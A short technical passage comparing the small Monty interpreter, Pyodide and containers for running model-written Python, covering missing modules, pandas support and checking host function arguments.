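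Missing libraries are the most common reason not to use a small interpreter. Monty cannot load third-party packages, and its versions of the standard modules are often incomplete. According to Pydantic, it lacks the modules `enum`, `io` and `string`, as well as `del`, generator functions and user-defined exceptions. A model trained on ordinary Python will use these and have to try again.

Monty's `csv` and `statistics` modules are enough for code that averages a column of a sales table, but not for code that needs pandas. The developer could offer a few pandas operations as host functions, but would have to check the arguments of each one, since `read_csv`, for example, also accepts web addresses. Pyodide can run pandas inside WebAssembly, but it includes all of CPython, and the developer has to examine every function the host supplies to it. If the code needs pandas and several other large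 libraries, running ordinary Python in a container will usually be less work.
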